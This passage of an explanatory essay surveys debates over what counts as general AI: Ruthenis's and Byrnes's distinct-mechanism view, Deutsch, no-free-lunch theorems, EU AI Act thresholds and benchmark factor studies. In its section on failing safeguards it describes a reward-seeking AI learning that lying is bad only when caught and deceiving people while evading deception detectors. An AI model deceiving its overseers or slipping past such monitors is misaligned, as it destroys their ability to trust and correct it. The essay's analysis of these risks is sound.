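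ARC Prize could reply that "any skill a human can" acquire includes skills that only a few people ever acquire. This reading is defensible, but it makes the definition much more demanding than "easy for ordinary people" suggests. A successor test closer to the original idea would give ordinary people and machines an unfamiliar job for several weeks and compare how much help each needed before doing it well.

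## Is general intelligence a distinct kind of mind?

Chollet defines intelligence by learning, but he thinks generality comes in degrees. Supporters of the distinct-kind view think general intelligence is a particular mechanism, which a system either has or lacks. A system without it might still know enough to pass most tests. On this view, test scores are only indirect evidence of AGI, because AGI depends on how the system gets its answers.

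Many of the detailed arguments come from people who work on AI safety, and they disagree about what the mechanism is.

### An all-or-nothing property

The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that a system is either an AGI or not, "with nothing in-between". The argument starts from two precedents.

At least one important ability, Turing-completeness, is all or nothing. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. Almost all programming languages are Turing-complete, but a pocket calculator isn't, however fast it runs.

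The other precedent is probability theory, which shows that there is sometimes only one right way to do a job. Suppose a reasoner gives every claim a number for how plausible it is and requires that two ways of working out the same answer agree. A few conditions like this are enough to force the reasoner to follow the standard rules of probability.

Ruthenis then applies both ideas to minds:

1. People can model anything that follows rules, from a ball to a stock market. If a model is too big to hold in mind, they use pen and paper, or group its parts together, as a chess player groups a series of moves into a strategy.
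2. The world is much bigger than any mind in it, so every mind has to rely on simplified models. Different subjects need different ones. The rules of grammar, for example, don't explain how stories work.
3. Nobody knows in advance what kind of model the next subject will need, so a mind that can cope anywhere must be able to build and use models of any kind.
4. People have this ability, and any other generally capable mind would need the same one.

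The mind also needs a planner that can use whatever model it builds. Ruthenis imagines someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. The person should win easily. Before imagining any games, they could notice that the center square lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two. Ruthenis thinks most animals can't do this, since they learn what to do with a new thing only by trying it.

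Ruthenis thought the language models of 2023 couldn't do it either. If a prompt sets a nonsense word such as "vulpnftj" equal to −1, a model can use it correctly in a sum, but perhaps only because it already has a procedure for variables, with a blank space for the name. A model with enough such procedures could handle almost any request without inventing a new one. Clerk, the imaginary office assistant, might master every existing tax this way and still be unable to handle a new tax that worked on entirely different principles.

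Turing-completeness and probability theory only partly support the argument that general intelligence is a distinct kind of mind. Ruthenis says the planner is all or nothing because it requires Turing-completeness, which is itself all or nothing. But a skill can come in degrees even if one of its requirements doesn't. Playing legal chess requires knowing the rules, which a person either knows or doesn't, but some people who know them play far better than others. The rules of probability theory determine the ideal answer, but following them exactly takes too much calculation for most real problems, so practical systems use shortcuts, and many different ones work.

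Ruthenis accepts that general minds can differ in memory, speed and how often they use the planner, which might be weak at first and usually go unused in favor of habit. This leaves a claim about what a mind could learn in principle, which is compatible with almost any level of performance. A weak AGI would therefore be very hard to tell from an advanced system that wasn't one, as Ruthenis admits.

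### Universal explainers and the core of intelligence

The physicist David Deutsch holds a similar view for different reasons. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls people universal explainers, meaning they can come to understand anything that can be explained. He compares this with other jumps to universality, such as the one in number systems. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, but ten digits can represent any number when their values depend on their positions. Similarly, he thinks a mind that can invent and criticize explanations can come to understand any subject.

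For Deutsch, an AGI would therefore be a person, with the same capacity to understand as any other. It could think faster and remember more, but it couldn't understand anything that humans never could. Ruthenis draws a much more frightening conclusion from a similar premise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a core of general problem-solving ability. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for making tools and outwitting one another, not for building rockets. People built rockets anyway, so the brain probably contains something more general than a collection of tricks for ancestral problems. This is good evidence that some skills carry over very widely, but weaker evidence for a sharp boundary between general intelligence and other kinds, because such a core could develop gradually and be stronger in some minds than in others.

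### One brain design

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, bases his case on biology. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and only some of that concerns the brain, so the instructions for a brain that can learn must be fairly short. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and spacecraft. Byrnes concludes that one fairly simple learning algorithm can do all of this without a redesign. He thinks that the algorithm is mostly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that nobody yet knows how it works.

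He expects AGI to come from someone rediscovering this algorithm, and calls the result brain-like AGI. It would build a model of the world, use the model to predict where different plans would lead, and learn from experience which plans bring reward. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) attributes the abilities of language models, by contrast, almost entirely to imitation. They learn to predict what a person would write next and then write it.

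Running a restaurant shows the practical difference. To prepare a language model for the job, a company might collect thousands of emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practice in. People who open restaurants mostly learn as they go instead. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel borrows a related argument from Byrnes that because experienced, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy right away, an AGI should be able to as well.

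The genome argument shows that a short set of instructions can produce general intelligence, but not that language models use the wrong instructions. The rules for training a language model are also short, and nearly all of the complexity is in what the model learns. One critic also finds it odd to use the brain as evidence for a simple core when it looks messier than a language model. Byrnes can reply that however messy the brain is, its design has to fit in the genome.

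His claim about imitation is easier to test. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that work. Byrnes cites a study in which models trained this way rarely gave an answer that the original model wouldn't have found within 1,000 attempts. Picking the best of about 1,000 options takes only ten bits of information (2¹⁰ is 1,024), while he estimates that imitation supplies hundreds or thousands. But reinforcement learning has since taken up a growing share of training, so results from early models may be weak evidence about the newest ones.

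Byrnes also guesses that brain-like AGI could learn everything from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card. A critic replied that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. That is thousands of times such a card's memory. A connection may not correspond neatly to a stored number, but this part of the theory has very little support so far.

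### Sudden gains and failing safeguards

Supporters of the distinct-kind view use it to argue that AI could improve suddenly. If general intelligence depends on one mechanism, a system may show little outward change until the last piece is in place. Ruthenis thinks the jump could be especially large now, because a planner added to a language model could draw on all the model's knowledge at once. There might be a delay, since people lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. Byrnes also expects a jump, reasoning that if the new algorithm needs little computing power, a small group could build a very capable system before governments or the big laboratories noticed.

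They also argue that safety methods could stop working when this change happens. For example, researchers might build a detector for the patterns inside a model that accompany deception, but a system that can invent new ways of thinking could deceive people without producing those patterns. Similarly, removing a dangerous skill fails if the system can work it out again.

Byrnes adds that we can learn little about brain-like AGI from today's friendly models. Language models behave fairly well because the people they imitate mostly do. A system that searches for whatever brings reward has no such tendency, and may turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He expects the same problem if language models become superintelligent, since he thinks they would first have to rely much more on that kind of search.

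Byrnes's safety argument could therefore hold even if he is wrong about the limits of language models. It could also hold without a sharp boundary between imitation and search, because developers might move from one to the other gradually. The problem would then probably grow gradually too, and researchers would have a better chance of noticing it. A commenter on his essay suggested that a model that starts by imitating people might keep roughly human goals as it gets better at pursuing them, which could avoid the problem. No superintelligent system exists yet to test either view.

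The other main use of this view is to question whether language models can lead to AGI, and those doubts also affect supporters' forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, predicted that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach it.

### Has AI already crossed the threshold?

Even a computer with only one kind of instruction can be Turing-complete. In the debate over Ruthenis's essay, a critic suggested that general intelligence may have a similarly low threshold, which ordinary computers and many animals crossed long ago. Later progress would then come from more memory and better ideas. Ruthenis replied that if such a simple, useful algorithm existed, programmers would have found it and would use it for everything from sorting lists to recognizing images. The planning algorithm becomes worthwhile only when a system also has a rich model of the world.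 That would explain why nobody has found it, but it also means that its usefulness depends on knowledge and computing power, which both come in degrees.

The same critic pointed to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which no real computer could run. Researchers have built limited versions, but these brought no great leap in ability. Ruthenis answered that general intelligence is what lets a mind work out for itself the specific ideas and rules of thumb that the limited versions lack. This answer moves the argument from generality to efficiency. AIXI is already as general as anything could be. It lacks a way to find good plans quickly, and one system can be slightly quicker than another at this.

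Culture is another explanation for the gap between people and other animals. Animals remember, plan and experiment, but they can't pass on much of what they learn. Once people had language, each generation could start with more knowledge than the last, even if brains stayed the same. Ruthenis replies that a species needs the special mechanism before it can have language and culture.

Byrnes offered some evidence that people can create language without a culture to copy it from. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language developed a new sign language together. He doubted that untrained language models would do anything similar. A critic cited a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents that started without any language developed simple signals with consistent meanings. Neither example settles the matter, because the agents'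 signals were far simpler than a human language, and the children's success shows that people have some special ability but not that it is one a mind either has fully or lacks entirely.

Ability could also rise smoothly and then very steeply. Suppose each useful idea leads, on average, to r further ideas, each of which leads to r more. One idea then eventually produces a total of:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

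The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8, and 10 when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, the total has no limit. A small improvement near 1 can therefore increase the total enormously, even though the system works the same way just above 1 as just below it. If AI develops like this, supporters could be right to expect sudden gains but wrong about the reason. Safety methods developed on a system just below the threshold might then still work just above it.

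### Searle's strong AI

The philosopher John Searle also distinguished between kinds of machine, but the difference need not affect what they can do. In a 1980 paper, he used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer running the right program really has a mind and understands things, and "weak AI" for the claim that computers are useful tools for studying minds. He accepted weak AI and rejected strong AI.

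In his main argument, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and passes back answers so good that the people outside think he is fluent, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer also only follows rules about symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

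The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that there might then be understanding in the man's head that he isn't aware of. That sounds strange, but the thought experiment already assumes something strange, a rulebook good enough to answer any question in Chinese.

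Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room behaves perfectly, so no test of its behavior could settle the question. A machine could do every job and discover new physics without being strong AI in Searle's sense. His question is therefore a poor guide to what AI will do, though it could matter a great deal to whether anyone should care about the machine's welfare. Ruthenis and Byrnes, by contrast, expect systems without the special mechanism to fail at something.

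### Learning a field that training left out

Byrnes proposes one such test in the discussion of his *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). Developers would remove everything about linear algebra, including later work that depends on it, from a model's training data. They would then give the trained model linear algebra textbooks and ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, while a person could succeed after weeks or months of study.

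His reason is the way language models process text. The text passes through a fixed number of layers, each building on the one before, and the model then produces one token, which is a word or part of one. Linear algebra is a long chain of ideas, and nobody can understand eigenvectors, for instance, without first understanding how to multiply by a matrix. If the chain has more steps than the model has layers, the model can't get through it in one pass. For the next token it starts again, and the only change is the token it just wrote. A student's brain, by contrast, changes while she reads, so in the fourth week she can understand a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first.

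A critic replied that the model can write down an explanation during one pass and use it in the next. Byrnes answered that these notes are just another textbook, and that no textbook could make eigenvectors clear in a single pass to a model new to the subject. The critic thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suited it unusually well. Current models solve long problems by writing out intermediate results and building on them, which gives the critic's reply some support. But these models already know the basic concepts, and the test would remove that knowledge.

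Byrnes said nobody had run this experiment. The nearest attempts use old books. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes Talkie, a language model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. According to the programmer Simon Willison, its makers are testing whether it can learn to write computer programs from examples. This is close to Byrnes's test, since Talkie's training data contains no modern programming.

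Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a harder version, in which a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 would have to discover general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar challenge for other breakthroughs. The AI could request results only from experiments that were possible at the time. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a small model on about 22 billion words from before 1900 and gave it the physics data of the day. It produced a few promising ideas about light, but it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

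A failure by a model this small is weak evidence about larger ones. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* reports that Talkie's makers hope to collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to match GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. A model at that level would still be far behind the systems now in dispute. Rediscovering relativity is also the wrong test for general intelligence, because almost everyone would fail it. Byrnes's version is fairer, since many ordinary students learn linear algebra.

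### What do the new proofs show?

In 2023 Ruthenis cited the lack of scientific breakthroughs as evidence that language models produced only variations on known ideas. In 2025 a commenter on one of Byrnes's essays complained that when asked for a serious proof, OpenAI's o3 gave a faulty one more than 95 percent of the time. Mathematics has changed quickly since then. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge that gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions. Later that year, the internal version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten open problems, as Huxiu reported. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

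A skeptic in the discussion of *Creative math research by AI as the latest sign of the end* argues that reinforcement learning only makes models better at finding lines of thought already in their training data. Byrnes similarly argues that models solve problems with existing concepts and don't invent useful new ones. This may be true, but it is a much smaller limitation than it used to seem. If mathematicians failed for more than 150 years to find the right combination of known ideas, finding it is a discovery by any ordinary standard.

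The proofs are therefore strong evidence against the claim that these systems can't do anything new. They are weaker evidence about the withheld-field test, because the models had been trained on nearly all published mathematics. AI also has an unusual advantage in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof step by step and provide feedback on whether the model has succeeded, which it can't do for a business plan.

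Deutsch would want an explanation as well as a result. In September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked him whether a future model would convince him if it worked out quantum gravity and could say which problems it had chosen and why. Deutsch agreed that it would.

In 2025 Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why nobody had found the brain's algorithm, suggesting that a proof might be short and still take people a very long time to find. He expected language models to help the search for a new kind of AI only as much as other research software does. That expectation looks much more doubtful now that AI has helped with the Riemann hypothesis, his own example of a hard search.

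### Founding a company and learning in a sealed box

In another of Byrnes's tests, an AI has to write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Critics point out that almost no individual could do this, and that most employees also need a manager to keep a project on track. But Byrnes compares AI with groups of people, who do sometimes manage it, so a fair test would let many copies of an AI work together. Current agents seem far from passing. The best still failed nearly four out of five freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, which were far smaller than running a company. But failing Byrnes's test wouldn't show that agents lacked a special mechanism, since they might just make too many ordinary mistakes.

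Byrnes's most ambitious test is a thought experiment about lasting, self-directed learning. Developers seal millions of AIs in a virtual world for thousands of years, with no new training data, then check whether the AIs have invented new sciences and technologies, as humanity did without outside teachers. Byrnes thinks today's language models would fail because they can't keep building on new ideas that exist only in their notes.

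One suggestion is to let the AIs train their successors. A million copies of a model could each work for a week, and the next version could learn from the results. Byrnes doubts this would work for long. Training a model on a random sample of its own output teaches it almost nothing, since it already predicts that output as well as possible. Training it only on its most likely answers makes it more confident without making it more accurate. Something has to pick out the good ideas, or mistakes will build up from one version to the next. A proof checker could do this in mathematics, but people developed mathematics for thousands of years without one.

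Nobody can run the full experiment, but there is some smaller-scale evidence. GPT-6 Astra didn't reuse the shorthand from its puzzle games in later tasks, which is the sort of failure Byrnes would predict. On the other side, Sakana AI described a method in February 2026 that turns a document into a small update to a model's weights almost instantly. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, by which he means learning that can keep building new knowledge indefinitely. An intermediate test could show who is right, such as checking whether a model that gets such updates every day is still improving at an unfamiliar job after six months.

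### What have supporters revised?

In June 2026 Byrnes said he regretted writing that language models would "plateau". He pointed out that chess programs get better every year but would be stuck at 50 percent on a test that was half chess and half sports trivia. He now says that language models may keep improving at some things and will always be bad at others that matter. In February he had said that their abilities would probably have surprised him.

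Ruthenis's views have changed less. In September 2025, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was more certain than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI. Ruthenis still gave about a 20 percent chance that they would transform the world or destroy humanity, so someone can believe that language models lack general intelligence and still take them very seriously.

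Byrnes's new wording is more accurate but harder to disprove, because a supporter can always drop a task from the list of permanent weaknesses once a model learns it. The view is most useful when supporters name the tasks in advance. Byrnes has named two that are much easier to test than a sealed box. He expects a language model to do worse than the inventor of a new kind of programming language at using it, if the language has never been on the internet. He also expects a language model to be bad at controlling an oddly shaped robot with a joystick, even after a month of practice, if it gets no reinforcement learning.

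## Is there a real boundary between narrow and general AI?

Ruthenis and Byrnes look for the boundary between narrow and general AI in a mechanism that a system has or lacks. Others draw it by the range of tasks a system can do. This criterion needs no theory of how minds work, and for decades it was easy to apply. Deep Blue, for example, took in a chess position and put out a chess move. It couldn't play checkers, even badly, because nobody had a way to describe the game to it.

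A language model takes in text and pictures, and with the right software around it can also click and type, so people can give it almost any task that can be done on a computer. The same model writes code, answers medical questions and fills in forms on websites. Because it will attempt nearly any task but do some poorly, it is more useful to ask how well it does each one. A line between narrow and general AI therefore needs a list of tasks and a passing score, just as a performance threshold does. This is one reason some researchers prefer graded levels of generality.

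If such a model were narrow because it only predicts the next token, people would be narrow too, because all they do is move their muscles.

One fairly sharp boundary remains, between systems that can take instructions for a variety of tasks and systems that can't. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, starts by excluding the second group. This requirement separates chess programs from chatbots, but even the unreliable chatbots of 2022 met it easily.

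### Three things "general" can mean

People who call an AI general often mean that one system does many tasks. A phone with 1,000 apps also does many tasks, but nobody calls it AGI, because somebody planned and built each app.

Others use "general" to describe the training method. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. The method was general enough to work for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate, narrow network for each. The chess network, for example, couldn't play Go.

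In a more demanding sense, a single system is general if it can take on tasks nobody planned for. The table shows that a system can be general in one of these senses but not the others.

| System | Does many tasks? | Can its training method produce many different systems? | Takes on unplanned tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No | No | No |
| Phone with 1,000 apps | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaZero's chess network | No | Yes | No |
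| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes | Often |

The last entry is "often" because Astra learned unfamiliar games without instructions but still fails at most of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Confusing the three senses leads to bad arguments. If a company's training method works in a new field, that doesn't make any one of its systems more general. A long list of tasks a system can do is only indirect evidence of whether it can do a task that isn't on the list.

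### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that general intelligence is mathematically impossible. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best known of these in 1997. Roughly, the theorems show that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of ones and zeros and has to guess the third. There are eight such strings. Repeating the second digit gives the right answer for four of them, and switching gives the right answer for the other four. If all eight are equally likely, neither rule beats a coin toss. No other rule does better, even with longer strings, because for every string that continues a pattern there is another that breaks it at the next digit.

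Now suppose 000 and 111 each come up 40 percent of the time, and the other six strings share the remaining 20 percent equally. "Repeat" is now right about 87 percent of the time and "switch" about 13 percent. "Repeat" does better because this world has some of the order that the rule relies on.

The theorems therefore imply that every learner needs assumptions and that no learner can be best at everything, but they don't rule out a system that is good at everything people care about. They average over all possible problems, and most of these have no pattern, so even a perfect reasoner could only guess. Useful problems have much more structure, and often share it. The theorems also don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, because it gives simple environments more weight instead of counting all environments equally.

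### Are people general?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that the term really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialized and only feels general to people.

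Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, meaning that with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. He was also impressed that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

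In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author make the opposing case. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required. Walking is easy for people but hard for robots, yet even Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, loses to programs that aren't especially difficult to write. They suggest that people don't notice such limits because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They add that, unlike Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

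Neither side's more abstract argument is very convincing. With enough time and memory, an old laptop could also compute anything computable, but it isn't intelligent without the right program. Nearly all the possible problems that people can't handle have no pattern, so nobody has a reason to solve them. The chess example shows that people aren't the best at everything, but a general intelligence doesn't have to be.

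Hassabis's examples of human inventions are better evidence because they show people taking on tasks that evolution never prepared them for, which is the most demanding of the three senses of "general". LeCun's side accepts that people can quickly learn a wide range of things, so much of this dispute is about whether "general" must mean "unlimited".

The two sides also disagree about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new. They expect specialists to do better because a system that uses all its computing power on one task should beat one that spreads the same amount over many. They argue against using the same AI to fold proteins and laundry,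 and their main example of a specialist is AlphaFold.

This argument about resources is separate from the no-free-lunch theorems, and its strength depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they compete. Programming and mathematics probably share a lot, while working with proteins and doing laundry share very little. They also accept that one system might match the specialists if it specialized internally, for example by sending each request to a different part of its network. Some large models already do this, and customers still see each one as a single general system.

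SAI is also an ambitious goal. A single system that could learn to beat people at any human task would count as AGI for Voss and probably for Chollet. The paper rejects some performance definitions because testers would need an ever-growing list of tasks. But measuring learning speed also requires choosing tasks, and the paper doesn't settle how to decide which ones are useful.

### Would a collection of narrow services be AGI?

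*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a way to get general abilities without building a general agent. In this model, called comprehensive AI services, separate systems each provide a service such as translation or engineering design, and other software can pass each request to a suitable service. Over time the services cover nearly every task, including developing new services.

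Suppose a firm replaces Clerk, the imaginary office assistant, with 1,000 programs and a dispatcher that forwards each request to the right one. If the programs do every task as well as Clerk did, the collection is AGI by any performance threshold that Clerk meets, provided the definition allows a group of programs to count as one system. OpenAI's Charter seems to allow this.

Then the government introduces a new kind of tax. Clerk could read the law and try to fill in the form, but none of the 1,000 programs covers the new tax. The collection can handle it only if one of its services can build the missing program. That development service makes Drexler's collection general in the open-ended sense. If a human engineer had to write each new program, the collection would be more like the phone with 1,000 apps. A supporter of the distinct-kind view could reply that the development service is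 the real AGI and the other programs are its tools.

Drexler revisited the model in 2023, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single technology, the language model, turned out to translate, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complex than a set of services. He also noted that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions, so a narrow service can run on a general model.

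*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) considers whether a collection of agents could become AGI without anyone planning it, a possibility it calls "patchwork AGI". For instance, a group of agents might produce a financial analysis report that none could produce alone, with one gathering the data, another doing the calculations and a third writing the text. Whether patchwork AGI emerges depends on common standards that let agents communicate, and on how cheaply companies can replace human work with agents.

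A group can have all the necessary skills among its members and still be unable to combine them. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to show how a team can have a combination of skills that none of its members has, but also reports that OpenAI researchers still find it difficult to make agents coordinate. In training, the agents easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the job. A fair test would therefore give the whole group a task and judge the finished result, since adding up its members' separate scores would count skills that the group can't combine.

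### How EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. A company can't easily check whether its model fits this definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

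The Commission admits that the amount of computing is an imperfect guide to generality, but prefers it because companies can estimate it fairly easily. The guidelines give examples of possible exceptions in both directions.

| Model | Training operations | Meets the rough test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Only transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
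| Only plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Generates text but can do few tasks | 10²² | No | No |

The exceptions are necessary because a transcription model can produce text and take a lot of computing to train, yet do only one job. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other definitions in the same article but not this one.

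The category is a class of product, and a model doesn't need human-level ability to belong to it. The Commission chose 10²³ training operations because that is typical for a model with about a billion parameters (adjustable values) trained on a lot of data. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so it would pass this rough test even though it scored zero on the first ARC puzzles.

The Act has a stricter category for models with "systemic risk", but that category isn't based on a comparison with people either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations matches the most advanced models. Its maker must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The maker can argue that the presumption is wrong in its case.

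Measuring generality directly would be harder. Burden and colleagues propose testing models on four broad abilities, including logical and quantitative reasoning, and finding the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. They would define a task's difficulty by the share of people who can solve it. Confirming directly that only one person in 100,000 can solve a task would mean testing around 100,000 people, so they suggest estimating the hardest levels from easier ones. They don't set a cut-off for generality, and they show that which models qualify depends on the cut-off and the type of average used.

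### Are narrow tools safer?

People often use the boundary to argue that companies should build narrow tools because such tools are safer and easier to govern. Drexler thinks a single powerful agent is riskier than an equally capable set of task-focused ones. The argument has some force. A program that only transcribes speech can't plan a cyberattack. Auditors can also check a simple credit-scoring program by changing one fact about an applicant at a time and seeing how the score changes, whereas nobody can check a general model's response to every kind of request.

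A narrow tool that is easy to check can still do a lot of harm. A faulty credit-scoring program, for example, could wrongly refuse loans to thousands of people. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, sorting job applications and marking exams among the law's high-risk uses, and a narrow program can do any of them. Since December 2026 the Act has also banned apps that make fake nude images of people without their consent, which are very narrow programs too.

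A focus on generality can also miss dangerous narrow models. The EU's rules on systemic risk cover only general-purpose models, so a model that could only design pathogens would probably fall outside them, even if it was more dangerous than any chatbot.

Narrow tools aren't clearly easier to govern, either. Only a few companies make the most advanced general models, while thousands could make narrow ones. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, while national authorities handle other AI systems. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, but the high-risk rules, which cover many narrow tools, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

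The safety argument also depends on narrow products having narrow abilities. A customer-service bot may be meant only to discuss refunds, but if its maker built it on a general model, a user might get it to write malicious code. Inspectors therefore need to find out what the bot can do as well as what it is sold for.

Even truly narrow tools can be hard to check once they work together. Ten services can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and testing each service alone doesn't cover these combinations. In the theoretical model in *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), an operator can make a group of agents start dividing up work just by improving how they communicate. The agents don't change, so testing each one wouldn't reveal what the group could now do.

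## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

Nobody can test a general system, or a group of agents, on every request it might receive. If systems that do well on one test usually do well on others, a few tests can predict much of the rest, and it makes sense to rank systems on a single scale from less to more generally intelligent. If abilities vary independently, a score on that scale is just an average of unrelated abilities. To find out which is true, researchers have analyzed the scores of hundreds of models using methods that psychologists developed for people.

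### The general factor in people

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise together. It is 1 if they rise in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated. Scores on different human ability tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. Researchers extract a common factor by finding the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between people. In humans, the general factor, or *g*, accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation. This method always yields a factor, and even with five unrelated tests that factor would capture at least 20 percent of the variation, so researchers check that it is bigger than random data would produce.

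A factor summarizes correlations and need not correspond to any single mechanism. Suppose a mind has 100 independent abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of 0.5, close to the human figure, even though this mind has no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of this kind in 1916. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* causes people's scores or only describes them, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

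### What studies of AI systems have found

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and removed near copies, which left 591. The models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and knowledge were all positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, well above the human figure, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation. Beneath that factor, the researchers had expected four separate abilities, taken from the same theory of human intelligence that Hendrycks's team used for its list of ten. They found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

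The human and machine figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the AI tests had thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck, and none measured spatial ability, memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac also left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model had learned in training.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used a similar factor in *Safetywashing* to check whether AI safety tests measure anything besides general capability, and found that many did not. Scores on MT-Bench, a common test of how well chatbots satisfy users, correlated at 0.79 with the factor, so a company could raise its model's score just by making the model more capable.

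Three analyses from 2026 also found a dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used 19 tasks from one collection of hard reasoning questions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten widely reported benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores taken from a public leaderboard on July 6, 2026, and counted a model separately at each reasoning setting.

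| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies found different numbers of smaller factors. Kearns's data supported five in total, and a 2023 study led by Ryan Burnell found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of models and tests. A set of tests made up only of written questions can't reveal a separate ability to fold laundry.

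### What is left after removing the main factor

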